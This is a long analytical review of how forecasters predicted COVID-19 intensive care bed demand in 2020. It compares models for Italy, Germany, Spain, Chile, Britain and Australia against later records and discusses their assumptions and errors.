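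The 14-day average error also understates how far off the forecast was by the end. The Harvey forecast of 20 March had an average error of 7.5%, but it predicted 4,773 patients for 3 April and the actual number was 4,068, an error of 17%.

Gitto and colleagues forecast each region separately, then scaled the results to add up to the national forecast. The forecast for Lombardy on 3 April was close, at 1,300 patients against an actual 1,381. For neighbouring Veneto, the forecast was 1,008 and the actual number was 335. The southern regions together had 455 patients, a third more than the forecast of 339.

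The paper argues that planners with these forecasts could have avoided Lombardy's shortage. It estimates that Lombardy was 513 beds short on 3 April, assuming other patients occupied half of the pre-crisis beds, and that an allocation based on the model would have left 114 beds to spare. The same allocation would have given Veneto 824 more beds than its COVID-19 patients needed. A national planner could not have known which of the two forecasts to trust.

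The paper, published in February 2021, tested the models on past data, and its preference for the Harvey model rests on the same four forecasts that measure the model's accuracy. The end date of the test also favoured the models, because the number of ICU patients in Italy fell from 4 April and none of the three curves can fall. The Harvey model uses the logarithm of the daily increase, so that increase must always be positive. These curves could not have helped a manager predict when to return beds to other patients.

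### Forecasting the next day in each region

A group of Italian statisticians published forecasts on a public website and a Facebook page during the outbreak. *An ensemble approach to short-term forecast of COVID-19 intensive care occupancy* (Farcomeni, Maruotti and colleagues, 2020) describes their method, which averages two models of data from the previous 15 days.

One model fits a curve to all 20 regions at once. Each region has its own level and trend, but the estimates also draw on data from the other regions, which makes them more stable where there are few patients. The other is a time-series model fitted to each region separately. Its expected count depends on the previous day's count and a trend, so it follows local changes more closely but is more easily distorted by a few unusual days. To choose how much weight to give each model, the statisticians left out the latest day and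 checked which mixture would have predicted it best.

From 17 March to 27 April, the next-day forecasts had a median error of 4 beds and a mean relative error of 9.2%. The 99% prediction intervals contained 99.4% of the 840 outcomes. The Lombardy forecast for 10 April was 1,202 patients, with an interval of 1,053 to 1,305, and the actual number was also 1,202. In Puglia, which was receiving patients from the north, the forecast of 79 was one bed too low, but the interval was wide, from 41 to 159.

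Occupancy is easy to forecast one day ahead. Between 20 March and 3 April, it rose by 1,413 in Italy, or about five beds per region per day, so simply repeating today's number would have given errors of a similar size. The intervals are more useful than the point forecasts because a hospital network can prepare for the upper limit. However, a day's notice is only enough to arrange a few transfers, and training staff or opening a new unit takes longer.

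### The Berlin, Lombardy and Madrid model

Ritter and colleagues started from reported cases, which should give more warning than ICU numbers. Their model has three parameters: the share α of reported cases who enter intensive care, the delay l between the report and the ICU, and the stay K, which is the same for every patient. The number of beds filled on day t is

B(t) = α × (cases reported from day t−l−K+1 to day t−l)

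In the best fit for Berlin, the number of patients in intensive care equaled 6% of the people who had tested positive between 6 and 17 days earlier. For Lombardy, it equaled 18% of the cases reported that day and on the two days before, with no delay. The best fit for Madrid was a share of 15%, a delay of three days and a stay of eight days.

The three-day stay for Lombardy is implausible. Even the median of nine days in an early report was too short, because 58% of its 1,591 patients were still in intensive care when the study ended. When Grasselli, Greco and colleagues followed the larger group until only 2.3% remained, the median was 12 days. The death rate in this group per day in intensive care implies a mean stay of about 16 days. High mortality is not enough to explain a three-day stay, since three-quarters of the patients stayed six days or more.

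While cases are growing, the admission share, the length of stay and the delay can offset one another. At Lombardy's growth rate of 23% a day, each extra day of delay reduces the calculated number of beds by 19%, because the patients come from an earlier and smaller group of cases. A higher admission share or a longer stay can offset this reduction.

| Share of cases entering ICU | Delay | Stay | Beds per 100 daily cases, growing 23% a day | Beds per 100 daily cases, flat |
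|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0 days | 3 days | 45 | 54 |
| 10% | 0 days | 9 days | 45 | 90 |
| 18% | 3 days | 9 days | 44 | 162 |
| 31% | 6 days | 12 days | 44 | 372 |

During steady growth, data on cases and occupied beds cannot distinguish between these four rows, so the best fit depends on small irregularities in the counts. In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2020, Ritter and colleagues used a different series of Lombardy case counts, with half as many cases by 21 April, and the best-fitting stay was four days.

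Assuming the same length of stay for every patient also makes the estimated stay too short. If stays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 16 days, they fill as many beds during 23% daily growth as fixed stays of seven days would.

Once growth slowed, the choice of row mattered a lot. From mid-March to 21 April, Lombardy reported roughly 1,500 cases a day, which would fill about 800 beds with the fitted values. Lombardy had 1,050 ICU patients on 20 March, 1,381 on 3 April and 851 on 21 April.

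The share of confirmed cases admitted to intensive care also changed over time. Lombardy's planners initially assumed 5%, a figure from China. By 7 March the share was 16%, because laboratories were overloaded and tests went mainly to seriously ill people. By 22 April it was 5.7%. When Ritter and colleagues refitted the model to each month of 2020, the typical error for Lombardy was 12% of average occupancy in March and 41% in June. For Berlin it reached 50% in May. They conclude that the model suits periods of exponential growth.

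All of these fits were retrospective. The Berlin data ended on 30 March and the Lombardy data on 15 March, but the July version included counts up to 21 April. The paper's projections show how various growth rates would have affected bed demand, and no hospital used them in the first wave.

### Chile from May 2020

Chile provides a better test because its forecasters published every report before the outcome was known. Cases rose sharply in early May, and by the middle of the month patients filled more than 95% of the ICU beds in Santiago. On 12 May the authorities asked the Instituto Sistemas Complejos de Ingeniería for help, and it delivered a first forecast within 24 hours. Goic, Bozanic-Leal and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19: Short-term forecast of ICU beds in times of crisis*, describe the forecasting system and the errors in 30 reports issued between 20 May and 28 July. Each report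 covered the next 14 days, because hospitals could carry out most measures for adding beds within a few days.

The researchers combined several kinds of model:

- The time-series model ARIMA, and ARIMAX, a version that also uses new cases.
- TBATS, a time-series method based on exponential smoothing, which gives recent days more weight.
- Three neural networks, one of which joined on 11 June.
- A compartmental model that moves patients from reported case to ICU to discharge.

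Like Ritter and colleagues' model, the compartmental model sends a share of reported cases to intensive care after a delay, but it varies the delay between patients and allows a shorter and a longer type of stay. It does not simulate transmission. The researchers took starting values from the medical literature, with stays of about 14 days for less severely ill patients and 21 for the most severely ill. They then searched nearby values for those that best predicted data held back from the fit.

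To combine the forecasts, they dropped the highest and the lowest and averaged the rest, usually four. They always kept the compartmental model, even when its forecast was the highest or lowest, because the doctors who read the reports wanted a medical explanation for changes in demand. They also inspected every forecast by eye and occasionally overruled the procedure.

Chile's public data had serious gaps. The government published the number of ICU patients and new cases in each region, but not how many patients entered or left intensive care or how long they stayed. It did not systematically report transfers between regions. Treatment was also changing. The head of Chile's intensive care society said that stays had risen from 10 or 11 days to between 14 and 16 because doctors were intubating fewer, more seriously ill patients.

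At first the researchers had only total cases, and they switched to symptomatic cases when the government began to publish them separately. When laboratories reached capacity in mid-June and daily counts became erratic, the researchers used a five-day average. In early July they learned from hospital staff that some patients on ventilators in emergency rooms were not included in the ICU count, and they added these patients to the series.

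The table shows average percentage errors for the Santiago region, which needed by far the most beds. The last two columns cover the second week of selected forecasts.

| Model | First week, all reports | Second week, all reports | Reports of 24 May to 3 June | Report of 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 4.1% | 9.0% | 24.4% | 8.0% |
| TBATS | 3.7% | 9.3% | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| ARIMAX | 4.2% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 18.9% |
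| Compartmental | 13.4% | 36.8% | 61.3% | 2.7% |

An average error of 9% in the second week is good for a hospital system under this much pressure. On 24 July, for example, the region had 1,109 ICU patients, and the combined forecast for two weeks later was 802. Its error averaged under 4% in the second week, whereas a forecast of no change would have been nearly 40% too high by the end of it.

The forecasts were less accurate than this average at the most dangerous time, while occupancy was still climbing. In six consecutive reports from 24 May to 3 June, the second-week forecasts were too high, with errors between 23% and 26%. The compartmental model caused most of this error. It was off by 61% on average and made up about a quarter of the combined forecast. During the rise, the median of all the models would have had an error of 6.5% over the full 14 days, instead of 9.9%.

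Keeping the compartmental model improved the combined forecast after the rise. During the plateau, from 23 June to early July, the combined forecast had an error of 3.2%, against 9.6% for the median, because the compartmental model erred in the opposite direction from the others. In the 28 June forecasts, every individual model was off by between 11% and 44% in the second week, but the combined forecast was off by 0.7%, partly by luck. Over the whole period, the combined forecast was only slightly more accurate than the median, with an error of 6.8% against 7.5%, and TBATS alone did about as well as the combination.

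### Turning points and the two-week limit

These methods can work for two weeks if the growth rate changes slowly, but they tend to miss turning points. In Lombardy, the early data gave little indication of where total admissions would level off. On a logistic curve that starts with growth of 0.246 a day, the rate is still 0.221 when the total reaches a tenth of its ceiling. That is the lower end of the 95% interval that Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi reported for their exponential growth rate. With data on 556 admissions, they could barely have distinguished a curve that would level off at 5,600 from continued exponential growth. Gitto and colleagues' curves did better partly because their earliest forecast used data up to 16 March, when growth had already slowed. The daily increase in Italy peaked between 17 and 21 March.

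Reported cases can show a turn earlier than intensive care numbers do, provided that people are tested well before they need intensive care. In Chile, the time-series models overshot the turn in late June, while the compartmental model's forecast of 20 June was nearly right, probably because it relied on new cases. In Berlin, the fitted delay between reported cases and intensive care was six days, so forecasters would have had about a week's notice. The delay in Lombardy was zero, so a forecast there depended entirely on the assumed growth rate.

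The number of patients on ordinary wards is another early signal. *Real Time Forecasting of Covid-19 Intensive Care Units demand* (2020), a European Commission study, forecasts ward and ICU patients together and reports reliable results for regions in Italy, France and Scotland.

A curve of ICU patients can also flatten because the units are full. Gitto and colleagues note that some Italian regions stopped admitting patients who were unlikely to survive. In Chile, the official series omitted ventilated patients in emergency rooms until the forecasters asked about them. In both places, a shortage of beds would have looked like a slowing epidemic in a model fitted to recorded occupancy.

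## Imperial College's Report 9: scenarios for Britain and the United States

In early March 2020 Britain had too few COVID-19 patients in intensive care for forecasters to extrapolate from their numbers, as they did in Lombardy. The government's advisers relied instead on models that started from infections. The best known came from Imperial College London. Its *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March, simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under a range of policies. In the simulation without any measures, demand for ICU beds peaked at more than 30 times the supply in both countries. The researchers called that scenario unlikely because they expected people to change their behaviour whatever governments did.

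### The simulated population

The Imperial team adapted an individual-based simulation it had built for influenza planning. The program divides a map into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people in households, schools and workplaces (Ferguson, 2023, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*). About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

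The researchers set R₀ at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They then adjusted the number of early infections until simulated deaths matched the deaths recorded by 14 March. In the simulation with no control measures, 81% of the population caught the virus. The SIR equations give 88% for the same R₀. The simulated figure is probably lower because people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, many of whom have already had the virus.

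Each policy in the model changes particular contacts. Under household quarantine, for example, everyone in a sick person's home stays in for 14 days. The team assumed that half of households would comply, and that their members' contacts would fall by 75% in the community and double at home. This detail helped the team compare policies but had little effect on the total number of beds projected. Ferguson says the British results were almost identical when the team later switched to a simpler compartmental model.

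### The bed assumptions

Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care, on average five days after their first symptoms, and that 30% of those would need critical care. Multiplying these shares gives 13.2 ICU patients per 1,000 infections. They also assumed that ICU patients would spend 16 days in hospital, 10 of them in intensive care, and that half would die.

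The evidence for these numbers was uneven. The share needing hospital care came from an analysis of Chinese cases, adjusted for the age of the British population. The 30% came from early reports from Britain, China and Italy, which a clinician had passed on privately. The death rate in intensive care was based on expert opinion.

Age made an enormous difference. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it.

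| Age | People with symptoms who need hospital | Hospital patients who need critical care | People with symptoms who need critical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 0.06% |
| 40–49 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| 50–59 | 10.2% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| 60–69 | 16.6% | 27.4% | 4.5% |
| 70–79 | 24.3% | 43.2% | 10.5% |
| 80 and over | 27.3% | 70.9% | 19.4% |

A sick person over 80 was therefore about 300 times as likely to need intensive care as one in their twenties. The team was still revising these figures in the last days before publication. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, in the version that went to the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), gives the share of sick children under 10 needing hospital care as 3.8%, compared with 0.1% in the published version. Both versions give the same results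 for mitigation.

### Projected demand

The researchers compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic while immunity builds up in the population, with suppression, which pushes the effective reproduction number below 1 and holds it there. The table shows their results for Britain with an R₀ of 2.4, and the last column divides peak bed demand by a surge capacity of about 5,000 beds. The mitigation policies, in rows two to five, last three months, except that measures for the over-70s last four. In the suppression policies below them, general distancing and school closure start when ICUs diagnose more than 200 new cases a week, stop when the number falls to a quarter of that, and restart if it rises again. The death totals for suppression cover two years.

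| Policy | Peak ICU beds | Deaths | Peak divided by surge capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 180,000 | 510,000 | 36 |
| School and university closure | 157,000 | 499,000 | 31 |
| Isolation of cases | 122,000 | 421,000 | 24 |
| Isolation and household quarantine | 85,000 | 349,000 | 17 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing of over-70s | 60,000 | 259,000 | 12 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing of everyone | 9,700 | 90,000 | 1.9 |
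| Isolation, distancing of everyone and school closure | 3,500 | 30,000 | 0.7 |
| All four suppression measures | 3,200 | 24,000 | 0.6 |

The best mitigation policy would have cut peak demand for intensive care beds by two-thirds and halved deaths, but that peak would still have been 12 times the number of beds available. The report's text gives a figure of eight times, which is based on the more optimistic of its scenarios for critical care needs. Closing schools as well would have lowered the peak further but raised deaths to 360,000, because infections would have come back when the measures ended.

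For the United States, the team projected 2.2 million deaths with no measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with the best mitigation. The projected American peak was later and flatter than the British one because the states would peak at different times.

On these assumptions, flattening the curve could not have been enough. If 81% of Britain's 65 million people caught the virus, about 695,000 would need intensive care, for a total of 7 million bed-days. Even if they arrived at a constant rate, treating them all in 5,000 beds would take almost four years.

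Suppression kept ICU demand within capacity only while it lasted, and the epidemic returned if the government permanently lifted the measures before a vaccine arrived. ICU demand peaked about three weeks after the measures began. With all four measures, the simulated population spent 74% of the time under social distancing.

Ferguson had sent the main results to the government's chief scientific and medical advisers the day before. In the email, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published as Ferguson (2023), he compared them with the 4,700 critical care beds that the National Health Service (NHS) thought it could provide. Under the planned policy, which was the best mitigation package, demand would peak at 60,402 beds. He wrote that staying within the limit required cutting peak demand by 98%, not two-thirds.

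### From 8.5 times capacity to more than 30

Imperial had given SAGE a much lower estimate weeks earlier. *Sensitivity of proposed UK sentinel ICU pneumonia surveillance*, which probably dates from late February, mainly examines how soon a network of ICUs would detect the epidemic by testing pneumonia patients. It also estimates that in an uncontrolled epidemic, demand for critical care would exceed supply by 8.5 times in the peak week.

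That paper assumed that 66% of infected people would have symptoms, 5% of those would get pneumonia, 16% of those would need intensive care, and each would stay seven days. Neither paper compares the two sets of assumptions, but both convert easily into ICU bed-days per infection:

Earlier paper: 0.66 × 0.05 × 0.16 × 7 = 0.037

Report 9: 0.044 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.132

The second figure is 3.6 times the first, enough to raise an overload of 8.5 times to about 30 times. Most of the increase came from a 2.5-fold rise in the share of infected people needing intensive care, and the rest came from the longer stay.

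The earlier paper also used an R₀ of 2.1 instead of 2.4, and counted 5,912 critical care beds instead of about 5,000. Converting the overloads into beds removes the difference in capacity. The earlier paper's peak was 8.5 × 5,912, or about 50,000 beds, and Report 9's peak of 180,000 is again 3.6 times as high. The bed assumptions can therefore explain the whole increase in demand. In an SIR model, the higher R₀ would have added roughly another 30%, so something must have offset it, perhaps the staggered peaks of the simulated towns and regions. Report 9's smaller bed count raised the overload from 30 times capacity to 36.

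The averages changed less in the final two weeks. At a meeting on 1 March, modellers and NHS leaders agreed to plan for 8% of infected people needing hospital care and 15% of those patients needing intensive care, or 12 ICU patients per 1,000 infections. By 14 March the hospital share had fallen to 4.4% and the ICU share had doubled to 30%, giving 13 per 1,000. Ferguson and colleagues nevertheless wrote that earlier planning had assumed half the demand. The age-specific figures fit that statement somewhat better. A government planning table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) puts the share of infected people in their seventies needing critical care at 4.4%, while Report 9's assumptions imply 7%.

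Better information about capacity mattered at least as much. At SAGE's meeting on 13 March, Ferguson asked the NHS representatives whether hospitals could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, even with surge beds. He recalls that they clearly said no, for the first time at a SAGE meeting.

### The assumptions against later British records

The English values that Overton and colleagues used for the first wave provide a check on each link. In the first row, the earlier SAGE paper's figure is the share of infected people with pneumonia.

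| Input | Earlier SAGE paper | Report 9 | English first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people who need hospital | 3.3% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Share of those who enter intensive care | 16% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Mean ICU stay | 7 days | 10 days | 14.5 days |
| ICU bed-days per 1,000 infections | 37 | 132 | 65 |

By this measure, Report 9 overestimated the need for beds by a factor of two, and the earlier paper underestimated it by almost as much. Report 9's ICU share was 2.4 times too high, but its figure for length of stay was about a third too short, so the errors partly cancelled out.

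The share of infected people admitted to hospital is the least certain of the English values, but deaths provide a separate check. Ferguson counts 127,100 hospital admissions and 40,800 deaths in the UK up to July 2020, or 3.1 admissions per death. Report 9's assumptions imply 4.9. Ferguson also cites his group's later estimates that 1.07% to 1.18% of infected people in England died in the first wave, including care home residents. Multiplying these rates by 3.1 gives a hospital share of 3.3% to 3.7%, in line with Overton and colleagues.

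The weakest number in Report 9 is its assumption that 30% of hospital patients would need intensive care. Ferguson explained in his email that doctors had found non-invasive ventilation through a mask ineffective, so more patients would need a ventilator. Later figures are much lower almost everywhere. Salje and colleagues found that 19% of French hospital patients entered intensive care. *A national system for monitoring intensive care unit demand and capacity* (Pilcher, Coatsworth and colleagues, 2021) gives 10% to 15% as the share who became critically ill in the early surges in Wuhan, Lombardy, London and New York.

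However, admission records can understate need. Kathryn Rowan, an intensive care researcher, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that data on ICU patients cover only those who reached intensive care. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said in March 2026 that the NHS had clearly been overwhelmed and that hospitals could not admit some patients to intensive care, according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026).

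If 30% of hospital patients had needed intensive care and 12.5% got it, hospitals would have refused it to more than half of those in need. Some of the gap may also come from how need was defined. Report 9 assumed that 71% of hospital patients over 80 would need critical care, but doctors often decide that a very frail patient would not benefit from a ventilator. Such a patient counts towards demand in the simulation but not in a hospital's own assessment. The true share of patients who needed intensive care was probably above 12.5% and well below 30%.

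The 5,000 surge beds also depended on assigning more patients to each nurse. From the end of March 2020, one nurse could be responsible for up to four critically ill patients, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*.

### Testing a scenario that policy was meant to prevent

Britain introduced the measures that the scenario left out, so the projected 180,000 beds cannot be checked against actual bed use. But several parts of the projection can still be tested.

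One error in Report 9 was that its modelled epidemic grew too slowly, doubling about every five days. On 20 March SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling subgroup, estimated in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that ICU cases were doubling every three to five days, which suggested a higher reproduction number. The slower growth made Report 9's projection of bed demand too low. With an R₀ of 2.6, its projected peak rises from 180,000 beds to 230,000.

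The faster growth also left little time for a decision. Ferguson had advised acting before ICU admissions passed 250 a week, and guessed that this was less than two weeks away. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Evidence about the Likely Impact on the NHS*, a chronology of official advice, records 55 patients in intensive care on 16 March and 335 on 21 March. Fuller reporting probably explains part of that jump, but if the counts are roughly comparable, Britain passed the threshold within a week of the email. The full lockdown began on 23 March.

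The suppression scenarios are easier to test than the scenario without measures because Britain tried suppression. With all four measures and an R₀ of 2.4, Report 9 projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, with higher figures for later starts. The UK had 40,800 deaths by July 2020. The projection was therefore too low for the policy Britain followed, even though Ferguson considers the lockdown stricter than anything in the report. Two likely reasons are that Britain started late and that the simulation did not represent outbreaks in care homes or within hospitals.

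The Inquiry estimated that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. That figure also comes from a model, and nobody can check it directly either.

Countries that later imposed few restrictions provide a rough test of the scenario without measures. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which locked down early in spring 2020 but had lifted most restrictions by the autumn. Its excess deaths equalled 0.25% of the population in November and December, and another 0.2% between March and May 2021. The 510,000 deaths Report 9 projected for Britain equal 0.8% of the population. The comparison is loose, since the Alpha variant drove Bulgaria's second wave and the two countries' hospitals differ, but it shows that voluntary caution can fail to prevent deaths on that scale.

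Ferguson was right that the case against mitigation did not depend on the exact severity. If demand is halved, as the later English values suggest, the peak is still about 90,000 beds with no measures and 30,000 with the best mitigation, which is six times surge capacity. Under the earlier SAGE paper's assumptions, the best mitigation policy would still need more than three times the available beds. In NHS England's own modelling, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), demand for hospital care would exceed supply even if only 20% of people caught the virus. The case against mitigation did, however, assume that people would otherwise behave normally while hospitals filled up.

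### Australia's 35,000 beds

Australian planners had a similar scenario. According to *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic*, their worst case was that demand would peak at 35,000 ICU beds around May 2020, 16 times the roughly 2,200 the country had.

*Coronavirus Disease Model to Inform Transmission-Reducing Measures and Health System Preparedness, Australia* (Moss, Wood and colleagues, 2020), by many of the same researchers, describes an SEIR planning model with an R₀ of 2.53. The model uses Report 9's ICU stay of 10 days and draws on its severity estimates. In the model, between 4.3% and 8.6% of infected people need hospital care, and about 29% of those need intensive care. The high British ICU share thus carried over into Australian plans, so agreement between the two models was not independent confirmation.

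In this model, isolating cases and quarantining their contacts did not keep demand for ICU beds within capacity. Reducing transmission by a further third kept demand within capacity in most simulations, if hospitals set aside three to five times as many ICU beds for COVID-19 patients as they had at first.

By 1 May Australia had recorded only 6,808 cases and 98 deaths. It had restricted travel from China on 1 February, introduced distancing in stages from 16 March and closed its borders to non-residents on 19 March. *Early analysis* estimates that the effective reproduction number was probably below 1 in every state from about mid-March, although it may have fallen below 1 somewhat later. Most early cases were linked to travellers, so the widespread local epidemic in the scenario never began. The outcome therefore shows that the government could avoid such an epidemic, but not whether one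 would have filled 35,000 beds.

In mid-April the same researchers also made a genuine forecast of ICU occupancy for the next two weeks. Assuming that transmission stayed at its current level, they expected occupancy to remain well below the 1,100 beds that hospitals could give to COVID-19 patients. A hospital manager could use this forecast directly, whereas the 35,000 figure supported the case for controlling the epidemic.

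### Whether such projections failed

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that early COVID-19 forecasting had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their list of reasons, including poor data, wrong assumptions, high sensitivity, weak evidence about interventions, lack of transparency and groupthink.

Report 9 based its estimate of the share of patients needing intensive care on clinicians' early impressions. Raising R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6, both values the team considered plausible, increases the projected peak from 130,000 beds to 230,000. In a paper given to SAGE on 25 February, Imperial acknowledged that there were no reliable estimates of how well the proposed measures would work, apart from school closure, even for influenza. The team released its code only in April, after the main decisions, but outside groups then reproduced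 the results.

Genuine forecasts often did badly too. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* compares models that predicted reported US cases, about two-thirds of which did no better than assuming the number of cases would stay the same.

The main defence of the alarming numbers is that they were scenarios, not forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes this point in response to the public health researcher Vikram Patel, who had accused early modellers of hiding huge assumptions behind frightening death tolls. It adds that forecasts of social behaviour can change the outcome they predict, because a dire prediction leads people to protect themselves. Report 9 did state its assumptions, and said on the first page of results that the scenario without measures was unlikely.

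This reply is sound but easy to overuse. If every low outcome is credited to the measures, no outcome can count against the model. The main disagreement is about how far people would have reduced their contacts without being told to, which Report 9 left out. Steven Riley, one of its co-authors, included it in a separate paper of the same date, *Low critical care capacity and high severity of COVID-19* (Riley, 2024). By Ferguson's account, Riley's model had frightened people partly suppressing the epidemic on their own, which stretched it to as long as 18 months. The model still projected 400,000 to 1.7 million deaths, because it assumed that infections would become four to five times as deadly when hospitals were full. Ferguson doubted both the duration and the size of that increase. Allowing for voluntary caution would lower the peak demand for beds, but nobody could estimate well by how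 much in March 2020.

Within the British government, treating a likely outcome as a worst case may have done more harm than the mistake critics worry about, which is that the public and politicians took worst cases for forecasts. Planners used a death rate of 1% of infections as part of a "reasonable worst case", but Ferguson thought it was the likely value, and later estimates supported him. He believes the label encouraged officials to assume that reality would be milder. On 10 March he asked the Downing Street officials at SAGE whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late".

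## England's two-week forecasts, March 2020 and after

Imperial's Report 9 projected demand over several months, but in the same week hospital managers needed to know how many beds COVID-19 patients would fill at the end of March. Hospitals had begun reporting admissions to a national system only on 11 March, and more hospitals joined each day, so the counts would have risen even if the epidemic had not grown. Forecasters therefore took the growth rate from one set of records and the starting number from another.

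### The London School forecast

Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) wrote a forecast for the government on 19 March. *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England* (Jombart, Jit and colleagues, 2020) reported 163 COVID-19 patients in critical care beds on 17 March and 70 new admissions on 18 March. Both figures include high dependency beds.

The team estimated the growth rate from Public Health England's detailed records of the first few hundred cases. They kept only people with no known link to travel or to another case, nearly all of whom had been identified in intensive care, and counted them by the date their symptoms began. Cases took about a week on average to reach the records, so counts for the most recent days were incomplete. The team therefore discarded the last 14 days and fitted an exponential curve to the remaining cases, people who had fallen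 ill by about 3 March. The estimated growth rate was 0.1 a day, equivalent to a doubling time of seven days (95% interval 3.8 to 41.4 days).

The team applied this rate to the 70 admissions and projected 251 admissions on 31 March. They then simulated each patient's length of stay, using one distribution with a median of 8 days and another with a median of 10. They assumed that the new restrictions would not reduce critical care admissions within two weeks, because patients are admitted so long after infection.

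The average forecast for 31 March was 1,367 beds with the shorter stays and 1,523 with the longer ones. The paper mistakenly swaps the second average with its lower limit. Its summary gives a range of 630 to 3,337 beds, which runs from the lower limit of one 95% interval to the upper limit of the other. The paper was available to the government's scientific advisers at their meeting on 23 March, but they did not discuss it, according to LSHTM's *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England* (2022), the page that later released the paper.

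The team put a revised version, *Forecasting critical care bed requirements for COVID-19 patients in England* (2020), online on 22 March. Its average forecasts for six scenarios ranged from 1,931 to 4,364 beds, with 95% intervals running from 921 to 9,568. The range of averages is not directly comparable with the earlier range, which measured something different.

The comparable averages rose by about 41% (from 1,367 to 1,931 with the shorter stays). The growth rate and lengths of stay had not changed, so the starting number of admissions had probably gone up. A count of about 100 admissions on 18 March instead of 70 would explain the increase, and late reports could easily have added 30.

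### Stay and reporting in the six scenarios

The public version combines the two lengths of stay with three assumptions about how many admissions hospitals had reported. These are the average numbers of beds for 31 March:

| Median stay | 100% reported | 90% reported | 80% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1,931 | 2,194 | 3,936 |
| 10 days | 2,171 | 2,426 | 4,364 |

Raising the median stay from 8 to 10 days adds 12% to the forecast at full reporting. The mean stay rises from 8.9 to 10.6 days, so the increase would be 20% if admissions were flat. It is smaller because admissions are growing, which is consistent with the growth formula.

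The reporting columns are harder to understand. If hospitals reported 80% of admissions, the true number was 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the reported one, so the forecasts should rise by 25%, to about 2,410 and 2,710 beds, but they double. In the 90% column, the forecasts rise by 14% and 12%, close to the 11% that simple scaling gives.

The authors do not explain the jump. Chance variation in the simulations is unlikely to be the cause, because both ends of the 95% interval also double. A calculation error seems more likely. The jump changes the headline finding, since 4,364 is more than all of England's 4,123 adult critical care beds and 2,710 is about two-thirds of them. The warning still holds at 2,710, though, because other patients normally left only about 700 beds free.

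### The Cambridge regional model

Deasy, Rocheteau and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and intensive care doctors at Cambridge, took less than a week to build the regional model in *Forecasting Ultra-early Intensive Care Strain from COVID-19 in England*. They fitted an exponential curve to the running total of confirmed cases in each of the seven NHS regions, using data from 13 March, and extended it for 14 days.

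They then estimated the share of new cases that would enter intensive care by adjusting early Chinese estimates for the age and sex of each region's population. The share ranged from 1.7% in London to 2.9% in the South West. They assumed that patients entered intensive care an average of two days after diagnosis, with enough variation that some got their test results after admission, and stayed an average of eight days. The group ran 500 simulations and compared the results with the number of critical care beds in December 2019.

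In London and the Midlands, COVID-19 patients alone would fill nearly 100% of normal capacity within two weeks. London had more beds per person but also more cases, while the Midlands had an older population. In the South East and South West, COVID-19 patients would fill about 20%, which was still a problem because other patients usually filled more than 80% of the beds.

The model's intensive care admission rate of 1.7% was too low for the cases to which the group applied it. Deasy and colleagues noted that England was mostly testing people ill enough for hospital, and they set the model's timing accordingly, but about 12% of English hospital patients went on to intensive care. At a rate of 1.7%, London's 1,019 beds would have filled only if about 60,000 Londoners had tested positive in roughly eight days, and such restricted testing could hardly have found that many. The model's warning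 therefore rested on far too many cases and far too few admissions per case.

The group did discuss bias in the admission share, but worried that the share was too high. They also acknowledged that individual hospitals could fill up well before their region did, because a region's beds are not a single pool.

### How many beds patients filled

The official count of critical care patients covers people with confirmed COVID-19 in intensive care and high dependency beds at 8 a.m., according to the notes to SPI-M-O's first combined forecasts (2020). The LSHTM team was forecasting this same count. It peaked in England at about 3,100 on 12 April, according to *Adapting hospital capacity to meet changing demands during the COVID-19 pandemic* (McCabe, Schmit and colleagues, 2020).

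The number for 31 March has to be estimated from later figures. Slides from the government's press briefing on 8 April showed that the number of critical care patients had risen 52% over the previous week (UK government, 2020), and the next day's slides showed a further rise of 5% (UK government, 2020). If England followed the UK pattern and had no more than 3,100 patients on 9 April, it had at most about 1,940 on 1 April. Numbers were still growing by around 12% a day, so the figure for 31 March was probably close to 1,700. This is a rough estimate because the percentages cover the whole UK and the government described the data as variable in quality.

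| LSHTM forecast for 31 March | Average | Compared with about 1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March, shorter stay | 1,367 | 20% too low |
| 19 March, longer stay | 1,523 | 10% too low |
| Public version, full reporting, shorter stay | 1,931 | 14% too high |
| Public version, full reporting, longer stay | 2,171 | 28% too high |
| Public version, 80% reporting, shorter stay | 3,936 | 2.3 times too high |
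| Public version, 80% reporting, longer stay | 4,364 | 2.6 times too high |

The first four forecasts were good given how little data was available, but this was partly luck. Occupancy rose about tenfold between 17 and 31 March, doubling roughly every four days rather than every seven. Gaps in the early counts exaggerate the rise, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

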